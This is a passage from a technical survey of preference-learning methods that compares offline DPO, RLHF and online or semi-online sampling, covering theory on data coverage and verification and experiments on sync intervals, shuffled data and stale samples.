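Here $\ell$ is the DPO loss for a given label, $\hat z_i$ is Qwen's label and $z_i$ is the human label. The second sum estimates how much Qwen's labels distort the loss. If the human-labelled pairs are a random sample, the expected total equals the loss with human labels on every pair. This holds even when Qwen's labels are poor, though poor labels make the estimate noisier.

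Where the human label and Qwen's label disagree, the correction pushes the training target past the human label. Pham and colleagues put equal numbers of human-labelled and synthetic pairs in each training batch, which doubles the correction. If Qwen's label is 0 and the human label is 1, the target becomes $0+2\times(1-0)=2$. At the start of training, when the policy's implied preference is 0.5, the distance to the target is 1.5 instead of the usual 0.5, so the pair affects the update three times as strongly as an ordinary pair.

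Mixing the two kinds of label without correcting the synthetic ones could do harm. The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 21.76 on PickScore, an automatic measure of human preference, when trained on the 1,250 human labels alone. Adding 3,750 uncorrected synthetic labels lowered the score to 21.71. DeDPO reached 21.91, about the same as the 21.88 from human labels on all 5,000 pairs. In blind tests, people preferred DeDPO's pictures to those from the uncorrected mix in 57.3% of decided comparisons for visual quality and 54.1% for general preference. However, they slightly preferred pictures from the model trained on all 5,000 human labels to DeDPO's. On a second dataset, where Qwen agreed with people 93% of the time, the correction made little difference to the automatic preference scores.

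These results are for images, and the biases of text judges may be harder to correct. Pham and colleagues compared DeDPO with a related method that Xu and colleagues had developed for language models. Xu's method scored 21.85 on the same image test but took more than twice as long to train, because it generates new samples during training. DeDPO's correction helped least when the image model supplied its own labels, raising the score only from 21.79 to 21.84. The mathematical guarantee requires a labeller that has not learned from the same human labels. A model that has fitted those labels will agree with them closely, which leaves little measured error to correct, even if the model is still wrong about the rest of the data.

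## What theory predicts about online sampling

Online sampling brings in no new human feedback when the only scorer is a frozen reward model, fitted to the same preference pairs that DPO would use. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, makes this precise. Let $H$ stand for the labellers' preferences, $D$ for the dataset of labelled pairs and $M$ for anything a computer derives from $D$, with or without random sampling. Then

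$$I(H;M)\le I(H;D),$$

where $I$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. DPO goes straight from $D$ to a policy, while RLHF makes a detour through a reward model that can only lose information. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask why the detour so often produces the better policy.

The puzzle disappears if people or a teacher model label new responses during training, because their judgments were not in the original pairs.

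### When RLHF and DPO have the same solution

Swamy and colleagues first prove that under certain conditions the detour makes no difference. Their simplest version sets $\beta$ to 1 and leaves out the reference model, rewarding the policy instead for entropy, which is the spread of its distribution. A policy can then serve as a reward model whose reward is $\log\pi(y\mid x)$. Fitting it directly to the pairs means minimising

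$$-\log\sigma\big(\log\pi(y^+\mid x)-\log\pi(y^-\mid x)\big),$$

which is the reward-model loss with $\log\pi$ in place of $r$. If policies and reward models can express exactly the same scoring functions, both fits give the same answer, $\hat r=\log\hat\pi$. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward plus entropy, and that policy's probabilities are proportional to $e^{\hat r}$. Since $e^{\log\hat\pi}=\hat\pi$, it arrives at the policy that direct fitting had already found.

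Suppose direct fitting gives three possible responses probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The fitted reward model gives them rewards equal to the logarithms of those probabilities, −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30, and reinforcement learning turns these rewards back into the same probabilities.

The proof requires the two kinds of model to express the same functions, a stronger condition than sharing an architecture. It also requires both optimisations to reach their exact best solutions, and assumes for simplicity that each has only one. A second theorem restores the reference model and shows that RLHF and DPO produce the same policy, provided the network can represent the policy that minimises the DPO loss among all possible policies. Neither theorem needs a large or varied dataset, so with too few pairs both methods produce the same poor policy.

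A third theorem concerns SPIN, which trains a policy to prefer a dataset's responses to its own. Swamy and colleagues replace its logistic loss with a linear one and draw the rejected responses from the current policy. The gradient is then the SFT gradient plus the term

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

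Because probabilities sum to 1, the policy's own samples cancel out on average, so linear SPIN equals SFT in expectation. The gains that Chen and colleagues got from SPIN are consistent with this, because they used a logistic loss and took rejected responses from the previous round's policy.

If online training wins in practice, at least one of these assumptions must fail. The two main explanations disagree about which.

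### Responses that the data does not cover

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, explain the gap by coverage. They suppose that the reference model wrote the dataset's responses, and they define global coverage as the existence of a constant $C_{\text{global}}$ with

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\text{global}}$$

for every policy, prompt and response. Some policy could put all its probability on a single response, so the condition amounts to the reference model giving every possible response a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{global}}$. A language model gives some probability to any string of text, but often so little that the constant is astronomically large.

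A case with three responses shows why DPO needs this. Suppose the reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never produces the third, and labellers have no preference between the first two. The ideal policy is the reference model. Yet a policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 has the same DPO loss, because the loss depends only on the difference between the first two responses' log-ratios, which is still zero when both fall to $\log 0.2$. The third response could be gibberish, and nothing in the dataset would penalize it. Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail in this way even when its implied rewards for the first two responses are almost exactly right, because any small amount of probability those responses lose must go to other responses.

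RLHF measures the KL divergence on responses that the policy itself samples, so the third response would appear in training and incur a penalty. If the reward model's outputs also stay between $-B$ and $B$, the penalty keeps the policy within a fixed distance of the reference model. The reference model has zero KL divergence from itself and an expected reward of at least $-B$. The RLHF policy must do at least as well on the objective, with an expected reward of at most $B$. Therefore

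$$B-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\ge -B,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathrm{KL}\le\frac{2B}{\beta}.$$

With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the divergence cannot exceed 20. The data then only has to cover policies within that distance, which gives a smaller constant, $C_{\text{local}}$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average squared error of the learned reward on the dataset's responses. DPO then falls short of the best policy by at most about $C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and RLHF by at most about $C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

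This argument drops the assumption that the two routes use the same functions, because it limits the reward model's rewards but not DPO's implied rewards. The limit is realistic, since trainers commonly clip or normalise rewards. Without it, RLHF would also fail if the reward model gave the third response an enormous score. The advantage may also be modest in practice, because a policy with bounded KL divergence can still make a few responses vastly more likely than the reference model does.

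Song and colleagues tested this explanation with HyPO, a method that keeps the DPO loss on a fixed dataset but adds the penalty DPO lacks, a KL term computed on new, unlabelled responses from the policy. On a summarisation task with the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a family of open models, HyPO raised the win rate from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. With the 1.4-billion-parameter version, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. No reward model scored the new responses, so online sampling can help even when nobody judges the quality of the new samples. HyPO still had a lower win rate than published results for PPO, which suggests that the missing penalty explains only part of the gap.

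### Coverage that improves during training

Requiring the dataset to represent every response is too strict, because models generalise. Song and colleagues give an example in which the reward depends linearly on a few features of a response. In that example, DPO can correctly raise the probability of the best response even though the dataset does not contain it, as long as the data covers those features.

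Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, use this kind of coverage and follow how it changes as the policy learns. Their policies have the form

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\phi$ is a fixed list of features and $\theta$ holds the weights to be learned. They assume that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, that some $\theta^*$ gives the ideal policy exactly, and that $\theta^*$ lies within a distance $R$ of the start. The coverage constant $C$ compares how much the features vary among the ideal policy's responses with how much they vary among the responses in the data. It takes the worst case over policies within distance $R$ of the ideal one. A large $C$ means that the responses rarely differ in ways that matter.

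On-policy DPO in this setting is iterative DPO with $n$ new pairs per round, which an oracle labels according to the true preferences. Once $n$ is larger than about $C$, the first round brings the policy closer to the ideal one. Its responses then differ in more relevant ways, so the next batch of labels reveals more about $\theta^*$, and the error shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches a floor of about $R/\sqrt n$. A learner restricted to $n$ pairs from the starting policy has, in the worst case, an error of at least about $\sqrt{C/n}$. To bring the error down to $\varepsilon$, the two approaches need about

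$$n_{\text{offline}}\gtrsim\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad n_{\text{on-policy}}\approx\max\Big(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\Big)$$

pairs in total, leaving out constants, further logarithmic factors and the number of features. With $C=1{,}000$, $R=3$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 100,000 pairs offline and about 3,400 on-policy. Both learners need roughly $C$ pairs before they get anywhere. After that, the offline learner has to multiply $C$ by $1/\varepsilon^2$ to reach the required precision, while the on-policy learner multiplies it only by a logarithm.

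These rates do not solve the original puzzle, because the oracle supplies new information about the true preferences in every round. Kim and colleagues separately analyse the case of a frozen reward model, for methods that train the policy to match differences in reward. Convergence is again fast, but online sampling can only fit the policy to the reward model, so the error cannot fall below the reward model's own error.

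If another model generated the responses, the offline rate depends on that model's coverage instead of the starting policy's, so a teacher whose responses resemble the ideal policy's could make offline data far more efficient. Kim and colleagues construct a fixed set of responses for this purpose. Mixing it half and half with the policy's own responses removes the dependence on $C$ and requires only two rounds. However, building the set requires solving an optimisation problem for every prompt, which is far from current practice.

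An accompanying experiment compared offline and on-policy DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a fixed reward model supplying the labels. The starting model had a length-controlled win rate of 32.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Offline DPO reached 41.3% after three passes over its data, while on-policy DPO reached 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% in successive rounds. The steady gains from on-policy DPO fit the theory, although the theorem assumes true labels and the experiment used the reward model's labels instead.

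### Why a reward model may be easier to learn

Swamy and colleagues favour another explanation, based on a gap between generation and verification. For many problems, checking an answer is easier than producing one. For example, judging a route through a maze only requires knowing that a good route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding the way from anywhere in the maze requires knowing the right direction in every cell.

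A similar difference separates reward models from policies. A reward model judges a finished summary, whereas a policy has to choose each token with all the possible endings in view. In the version without a reference model, the ideal policy's preference for the next token $a$ after a partial response $s$ is

$$Q(s,a)=\log\sum_{y\text{ beginning with }s,a}e^{r(x,y)},$$

up to a constant that is the same for every $a$. DPO has to learn $Q$ from the preference pairs. RLHF only has to learn $r$ from them, and it can work out the consequences for each token by sampling and scoring, which takes computation but no further labels.

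If both networks can express the same functions, a learner would seem to face equally many candidates either way. Swamy and colleagues respond that neural networks tend to find simple functions first, and from fewer examples. If reward-model training in effect considers only simple rewards, the reinforcement learning step can reach only the policies that are best for some simple reward. Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF then gives the same result as fitting the preference pairs directly within that smaller set of policies, as long as the network can represent the policies involved and the best policy in the set corresponds to a simple reward. No one knows how to impose the same restriction on DPO directly.

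Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove the advantage in a constructed case where responses are two tokens long and the part of the reward to be learned depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. A suitable method can learn this reward from $n$ pairs with an error of about $k\log d/n$, whereas DPO's error is at least about $d/n$. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, those expressions are about $69/n$ and $1{,}000/n$. DPO loses the benefit of sparsity because the policy's probabilities for the first token must depend on what the second is likely to be, which mixes the reward with the reference model's probabilities. The proof covers only two-token responses, though the same reasoning would apply to longer ones.

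### Testing the explanations on summarisation

To compare the explanations in practice, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts. They fitted a DPO policy and a reward model to the same human-labelled pairs, starting from the same SFT model. For the online runs, a policy generated 25 summaries per prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries formed a new pair for DPO. Because both routes used DPO, the optimiser could not explain a difference between them. The hyperparameters and number of updates were also the same when both started from the SFT model. GPT-4o judged the results on 600 prompts. The online runs had win rates 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed roughly constant when the researchers trained on smaller fractions of the data.

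These runs were only loosely online. To save computation, the researchers sampled all the responses in one batch from the policy at the start of the run. Judged by sync interval, this is offline DPO on self-generated data, or another round of iterative DPO if the run starts from a DPO policy. The experiment therefore tests the value of having a reward model rank the policy's own responses, but not the value of continually sampling new responses as the policy changes.

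Further runs weakened several rival explanations:

- **More training.** A second pass over the original pairs did not remove the gap.
- **Better regularisation.** Both routes used the same form of penalty, and the gap remained. This does not exclude the coverage argument, because DPO applies its penalty only to responses in its dataset, and the two datasets differed.
- **Easier optimisation.** Extra samples might help even if they are logically redundant, as extra numbers make a sudoku easier to solve. The researchers added prompts from the SFT dataset, which nearly tripled the training data for the online run, and the win rate barely moved.
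- **More varied data for the reward model.** The human-labelled pairs came from many different models, and reward models might make better use of such variety. The researchers replaced them with pairs written only by the SFT model and labelled by GPT-4o. A further round with a reward model still improved the DPO policy.
- **Better generalisation to unfamiliar responses.** *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) had found that DPO's implied reward consistently did worse than an explicit reward model. Swamy and colleagues found the same weakness on held-out pairs of the familiar kind, so unfamiliarity cannot be the root cause.

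The experiment with GPT-4o's labels also poses a problem for the paper's explanation. When the reward model ranked new responses from the SFT model, the resulting policy only matched offline DPO, whose pairs now came from the SFT model too. If reward models made learning easier in general, this policy should have outperformed offline DPO. The result suggests that much of the original lead came from training on the policy's own responses.

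A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. This supports the idea that verification is easier than generation, since judging summaries seems simple enough for a small network. Swamy and colleagues also predicted that the gap between online and offline training would close on tasks where judging is as hard as writing, and they tested this in two ways. With two-word summaries, where a policy has little to plan, the further round with a reward model gained only about one percentage point. In the other test, the reward was the overlap with a particular human-written summary, so a perfect judge would have to know that summary and could copy it. The further round brought no improvement there, even though a second pass of offline DPO helped slightly, which shows that improvement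 was still possible.

Both outcomes match the prediction, but other explanations fit them too. A fixed dataset can cover two-word summaries far better than long ones, so the coverage argument also predicts a smaller gap for the short ones. A reward model that is not given the human-written summary may measure overlap with it poorly.

### A challenge from implicit reward models

An explicit reward model ranks held-out responses more accurately than DPO's implied reward, and Swamy and colleagues took this as a sign that DPO has to learn the harder task of generating correct responses. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that it does not. For the implied reward to rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$, the total probability of correct responses need not grow by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$.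 With $\delta=\beta$, a policy that produces a correct response once in a million attempts could learn to rank all responses correctly while still producing a correct one fewer than three times in a million.

They confirmed this with a puzzle that asks for a route through a network of points that visits each point once and returns to the start. Such a route is much harder to find than to check. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with the DPO loss told correct routes from incorrect ones on new networks 99.3% of the time, but it never generated a correct route. An explicit reward model told them apart 98.0% of the time.

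Their own explanation is that the implied reward depends too much on exact wording. This reward is a sum of token log-probabilities, so raising the reward of one response can lower that of a paraphrase. In one experiment, models learned to prefer statements of agreement to statements of disagreement. Explicit reward models were right every time on reworded versions of the same statements, while implied rewards were right about 2% of the time. The gap was smaller on realistic data. The table gives average accuracy for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, all trained on UltraFeedback.

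| Test pairs | Explicit reward model | DPO's implied reward |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The implied reward did better on mathematics and code, so explicit reward models do not generalise better everywhere. Razin and colleagues accept that a generation-verification gap may still explain why RLHF produces better policies. Their results show only that the accuracy of reward models is not evidence for this gap, and they suggest sensitivity to wording as another possible cause.

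### When the networks cannot represent the ideal answer

Most of these proofs assume that the networks can represent the true reward or the ideal policy. Shi and colleagues drop that assumption and ask which method would perform best with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy express the ideal policy? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both reach the ideal policy |
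| Yes | No | RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and online DPO may not close the gap |
| No | Yes | DPO does at least as well as RLHF |
| No | No | Either can win. If both networks express the same functions, RLHF and offline DPO tie, and online DPO can beat both |

Sampling online therefore does not guarantee a better policy. With a weak reward model, RLHF can learn the wrong behaviour where DPO would have learned the right one from the pairs. Online DPO can fail to compensate for a weak policy network, even with a carefully designed sampler. Small experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 matched the predicted directions. The analysis assumes that online DPO receives labels that follow the true preferences, as do the coverage theorems of Kim and colleagues, so online DPO's possible advantage in the last row may not hold when a frozen reward model supplies the labels.

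Coverage and easier verification both remain plausible explanations, and both can contribute. A simple reward model may be easier to learn from a given set of pairs, and online sampling may then keep the policy where that reward model is reliable. The proofs cannot establish how large either effect is. Their rates describe worst cases and leave out constants, and Kim and colleagues assume fixed features, whereas a real network's features change as it trains. No one can compute $C$ for a working language model, so developers cannot use the theory to decide whether to refresh responses at every update, every hundred updates or not at all. Tang and colleagues and Lanchantin and colleagues studied that question experimentally by varying when the responses are sampled.

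## Experiments that change only when the responses are sampled

An experiment can isolate the effect of sampling time by fixing the starting model, prompts, scorer and loss, and varying only how often the policy supplies new responses. Lanchantin and colleagues came close to this design. They started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, and varied the sync interval $s$, the number of updates between refreshes of the generator. The same kind of scorer labelled the responses in every run, and no teacher model wrote any of them.

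### One model trained at several sync intervals

The mathematics runs used problems with known answers from the NuminaMath dataset. The policy wrote several solutions to each problem, and a program checked the final answers. One correct solution, picked at random, became the chosen response, and one incorrect solution became the rejected response. The trainer skipped a problem if its solutions were all correct or all incorrect.

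The chat runs used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. An open reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the policy's responses, and the best and worst formed the preference pair. Each update used 32 prompts, so a full run of 1,500 updates used each prompt about 48 times.

For comparison, Lanchantin and colleagues also trained with GRPO, using only samples from the current policy. They did not try it with older samples because the proof behind PPO's correction for such samples does not apply to GRPO, which assigns a single advantage to the whole response.

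The table shows the results, in percent. The mathematics and chat scores come from separate models. GPT-4-1106 judged the responses for AlpacaEval 2.0 and GPT-4o judged those for Arena-Hard. AlpacaEval 2.0's length-controlled win rate adjusts for judges' tendency to favour longer responses.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath test | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
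| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=5$ | – | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s=1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline training was far from useless. It delivered 6.3 of the 11.3 points that online DPO gained on Math500, and 25.9 of the 55.8 points on AlpacaEval. Refreshing the generator now and then recovered most of the rest. The share of the gap between offline and online DPO that a sync interval $s$ closes is

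$$\frac{\text{score}_s-\text{score}_\infty}{\text{score}_1-\text{score}_\infty}.$$

This share is 104% on Math500 and 91% on the NuminaMath test with $s=100$, and 95% on AlpacaEval with $s=10$. A developer can therefore let the generator fall well behind the learner with little loss in performance, and can generate many responses in parallel between refreshes.

The chat results are less consistent. On Arena-Hard, $s=10$ closed 39% of the gap and $s=5$ closed 95%, but AlpacaEval put those two runs in the opposite order. It is hard to tell how much of this is chance. For the mathematics tests, Lanchantin and colleagues sampled 50 solutions per problem, which gave standard errors of about half a point on NuminaMath, one to two points on Math500 and four to seven points on AMC23. Offline DPO is clearly behind on NuminaMath, but the errors on AMC23 are too large to rank any of the trained models.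 These errors measure only how much a finished model's answers vary. Repeating the training could produce larger differences, so a lead of a point or two between the refreshed runs is weak evidence that one is better.

The experiment also leaves a wide range of intervals untested for chat. Lanchantin and colleagues dropped $s=100$ there because it was too unstable with their settings. An interval of 10 still means 150 refreshes in a full run, whereas iterative DPO often has only two or three. The results therefore don't show whether a few rounds would be enough. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues described earlier, on-policy DPO was still improving in its third round.

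The choice between DPO and GRPO mattered much less than whether the generator ever received new weights. Online DPO was 8 points ahead of GRPO on AlpacaEval and 4 points behind on Arena-Hard, and the two were within a point of each other on all three mathematics tests. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried a loss that pairs every correct solution with every incorrect one, and another that adds the GRPO loss to it. Neither changed the results substantially. The early debate about DPO was over whether preference training needs reinforcement learning, but in these runs fresh samples mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

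The mathematics runs differed in their reference models as well as in when responses were sampled, which weakens the comparison. In the online and semi-online runs, the reference model received the policy's latest weights at each refresh, while the offline run kept its original reference model. With the refreshed models, DPO's penalty measured how far the policy had moved since the last refresh, so the policy was freer to move a long way from its starting point. Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference model because online runs with a fixed one sometimes collapsed into very short responses. The chat comparison isolates sampling time better, because the reference model stayed fixed throughout and the main training settings were identical.

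### Length and the choice of checkpoint

A different weakness of the chat comparison is that all the scores came from models. Athene-RM-8B tends to give longer responses higher rewards, and responses generally grew longer during the online and semi-online runs. Lanchantin and colleagues tried to limit this effect by evaluating the checkpoint, or saved version of the policy, with the highest length-adjusted reward on about 470 held-out prompts.

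The reward model that trained the policy also selected the version to test. AlpacaEval also corrects for length, but neither correction removes other preferences that Athene-RM-8B and the GPT-4 judges may share. Online training is better at raising the reward, so it would benefit more from any shared preference that people do not have. No human raters compared the responses. The 30-point gap on AlpacaEval is probably too large for shared preferences to explain all of it, and offline DPO also trailed in mathematics, where a program scored the responses.

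After online training on chat prompts alone, the model's accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%, a loss that the chat tests don't measure. Training on chat and math prompts together raised accuracy to 57.3% and kept the gains in chat. Lanchantin and colleagues ran these checks only for online DPO, so the loss from offline training might be larger or smaller.

Selecting the best checkpoint from each run does not control for KL divergence from the starting model, so online DPO might have scored higher simply because it moved further from that model. An earlier experiment had controlled for this.

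### Comparing policies at equal KL divergence

In 2024, Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared online and offline training by plotting performance against KL divergence from the starting model. This let them see which method performed better at the same divergence.

They replaced human judgment with a model so that they could measure the true preferences exactly. They fitted an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model to existing labelled pairs, then used it to relabel those pairs and treated its preferences as the truth. The offline run trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online run, they fitted a second preference model, the same size as the policy, to the same pairs and used it to label the policy's new responses. The golden model did not label those responses, so both runs began with the same information. They repeated the experiment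 on four datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots.

Both routes used a loss called IPO, which is close to DPO. For one preference pair it is

$$\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}-\frac12\Big)^2.$$

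The DPO loss keeps falling as the chosen response's log-ratio rises further above the rejected one's, while the IPO loss reaches zero at a fixed gap, which is 5 when $\beta=0.1$.

Tang and colleagues scored each policy by having it answer 2,048 prompts and using the golden model to compare its responses with those of a fixed opponent. The opponent was a policy trained online against the golden model itself, an advantage that neither method could have in practice. For the offline method, they pooled results from several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths. They used a single setting for the online method, so any benefit from tuning went to the offline method.

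On all four datasets, performance as judged by the golden model rose with KL divergence, then fell as each policy fitted flaws in the smaller preference model or chance features of the fixed dataset. Online training generally did better at the same KL divergence, so greater divergence alone does not explain its advantage. It also reached a higher peak on every dataset. The difference between online and offline training was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two datasets.

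### Replaying the online run's own data

Online training may do better because it sees a wider variety of responses. Tang and colleagues tested this by training an offline learner on every pair that the online run had generated and labelled, in 4,000 batches of 32.

When the learner received the batches in their original order, it reproduced the online run almost exactly, as it must, because the starting weights, data and updates were all the same. When it received the same responses and labels in random order, most of the online advantage disappeared on three of the four datasets, and the result was little better than ordinary offline training. On the fourth, Chatbot Arena, training on the shuffled pairs came much closer to the online result.

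Variety alone therefore can't explain the gap. The order matters because each batch came from the current policy, so it contained responses the policy was likely to give at the time. After shuffling, a nearly finished policy may be learning from mistakes it stopped making thousands of updates ago. The test doesn't refute the coverage argument of Song and colleagues, because that argument concerns a penalty computed on the policy's current responses, which shuffled data doesn't provide.

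Tang and colleagues also varied the amount of shuffling, and performance dropped only when the order was substantially disturbed. Mild shuffling has roughly the same effect as a sync interval above 1, since each update uses responses from a slightly different version of the policy. The result was therefore an early sign that semi-online training would work.

Offline developers could not obtain even the shuffled data, because producing it requires an online run. Taking the responses from one strong model is more practical. Tang and colleagues used the finished online policy to generate both responses to every prompt and the golden model to label them. Offline training on these pairs improved only slightly on the SFT model, and the win rate stayed low, although the policy that generated the data had a very high win rate.

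One possible reason is that two responses from the same strong policy are too alike. To check, the researchers paired the finished policy's responses with those from an earlier stage of the online run, after 800 updates. The responses in these pairs differed more, but the results were no better. Results did improve when at least one response in each pair came from the SFT model, where training starts. The original dataset was also hard to beat, and the SFT model had learned from the responses in it. For offline data, the responses' closeness to the starting policy mattered more than their quality.

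This suggests that building preference pairs from a much stronger teacher is risky. It also supports Rafailov and colleagues' advice to run SFT on the chosen responses before DPO.

How much order matters may depend on the loss. In another set of runs, Tang and colleagues trained the policy only to imitate the better response in each pair. Online training still did better than offline training on most datasets, but training on shuffled online data now did about as well as the online run. A possible reason is that IPO and DPO also lower the probability of the rejected response, which is probably less useful when the policy would no longer write it. The experiments did not test this explanation directly.

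Tang and colleagues showed that a common measure of progress, accuracy on a fixed set of preference pairs, can mislead. When they used each policy's implied reward to rank the pairs in the preference dataset, offline policies were 60% to 70% accurate, while online policies stayed slightly below 50%, no better than guessing. Yet the online policies wrote better responses, so a developer who tracked only this accuracy would have chosen the wrong policy.

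Larger policies narrowed the gap slowly. Tang and colleagues repeated the runs with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, keeping the smaller preference model. On two of the three datasets they plotted, the gap between online training and training on the shuffled data shrank considerably as the policy grew, while the gap for ordinary offline data shrank less. The trend on Chatbot Arena was unclear. All these policies are small by current standards and come from an old model family, T5, and the researchers tested them on prompts from the training set. The ablations are therefore better evidence of why sampling time matters than of how large its effect would be today.

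### The value of an online pair

If the policy learns more from fresh responses, it should need fewer of them. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured this in *LIONs* at Columbia University, using Gemma-2b, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google. They trained the model with SFT, then with offline DPO on 10,000 pairs, and used the resulting policy to generate five responses per prompt. Pair-RM, a small judge model, picked the best and worst of the five.

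The chat test used the Arena-Hard questions, and GPT-4o compared each response with one from GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenLLM is a set of tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

| Training | Chat win rate | OpenLLM average |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 8.8% | 54.67% |
| Offline DPO, 10,000 pairs | 12.7% | 55.31% |
| Offline DPO, 100,000 pairs | 14.9% | 55.96% |
| Offline DPO, 10,000 pairs, then 1,000 new pairs | 12.7% | 55.32% |
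| Offline DPO, 10,000 pairs, then 5,000 new pairs | 13.4% | 55.31% |
| Offline DPO, 10,000 pairs, then 10,000 new pairs | 14.6% | 55.32% |

In chat, 10,000 new pairs had roughly the same effect as 90,000 additional offline pairs. Yu and colleagues sampled all the responses for the extra stage at once, so the stage they call online is a single round of iterative DPO. This makes the result more encouraging for a small developer, who could manage one round without running a generator throughout training.

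The nine-to-one ratio probably overstates the value of fresh sampling, because the prompts differed too. About two thirds of the offline data came from two human-labelled collections, one of them made up of summaries of forum posts. The new pairs all used prompts from UltraFeedback, which are closer to the questions in the chat test. The offline data and the new pairs also had different judges.

The new pairs did not improve the OpenLLM average, while the larger offline dataset raised it slightly. Yu and colleagues suggest that a policy is unlikely to pick up new knowledge or skills from its own responses. One advantage of offline data is that it can include other models' responses, which can contain facts and methods the policy lacks. A comparison using only self-generated responses cannot measure this advantage.

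### Later tests of stale samples

Lanchantin and colleagues left open how well GRPO works with old samples. Two papers from 2026 give results that seem to conflict. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* trained Qwen3-8B-Base for 1,600 updates and varied the number of updates made on each batch of samples. Raising this number from 4 to 16 lowered average accuracy for GRPO and two related algorithms, DAPO and GSPO.

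*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) instead found that old samples stay useful for a long time. One experiment trained only on a fixed set of responses, eight per prompt, and varied the number of updates by changing the batch size. The average score on five mathematics tests was 42.6% after 314 updates, 43.8% after 629 and 44.2% after 1,259. The extra updates did not badly damage the policy, though the smaller batches may have contributed to the higher scores.

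The results differ because the experiments held different things constant. With a fixed number of updates, staler samples mean that the policy learns from fewer responses in total, and its accuracy falls. With a fixed number of responses, the policy learns more from each one if it makes more updates. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* fixed the number of updates at 4,096 and also found that occasional refreshes were still important. Generating responses takes a lot of compute, so a developer with a small budget may sensibly accept some staleness that would look harmful in a comparison based on updates alone.

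Several applied projects already use semi-online training. *CoRe* (2026) trains a model to rewrite search queries for a video service, in phases, on responses from the latest policy. It reports experience consistent with semi-online training closing most of the gap between offline and online training. *Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (2026) uses a semi-online form of DPO to design proteins, relying on the results of Lanchantin and colleagues.

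*How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) compared online and offline DPO on a protein task, repeating the training with five random seeds. Most of the language-model experiments lack such repeated runs. Each method was allowed 100, 500 or 1,000 calls to a scoring procedure. The measure was the TM-score, which rates how closely two protein structures match on a scale from 0 to 1. With 100 calls, the difference was negligible. With 1,000, online DPO averaged 0.708, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget. This supports online sampling, but the test used a single protein, and every call returned new information about the true objective. A frozen reward model can't provide that, so the gap could be smaller in language-model training.

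### Newer and larger language models

Controlled comparisons still tend to use small policies. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026), for example, used a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. Lanchantin and colleagues tested only one starting model.

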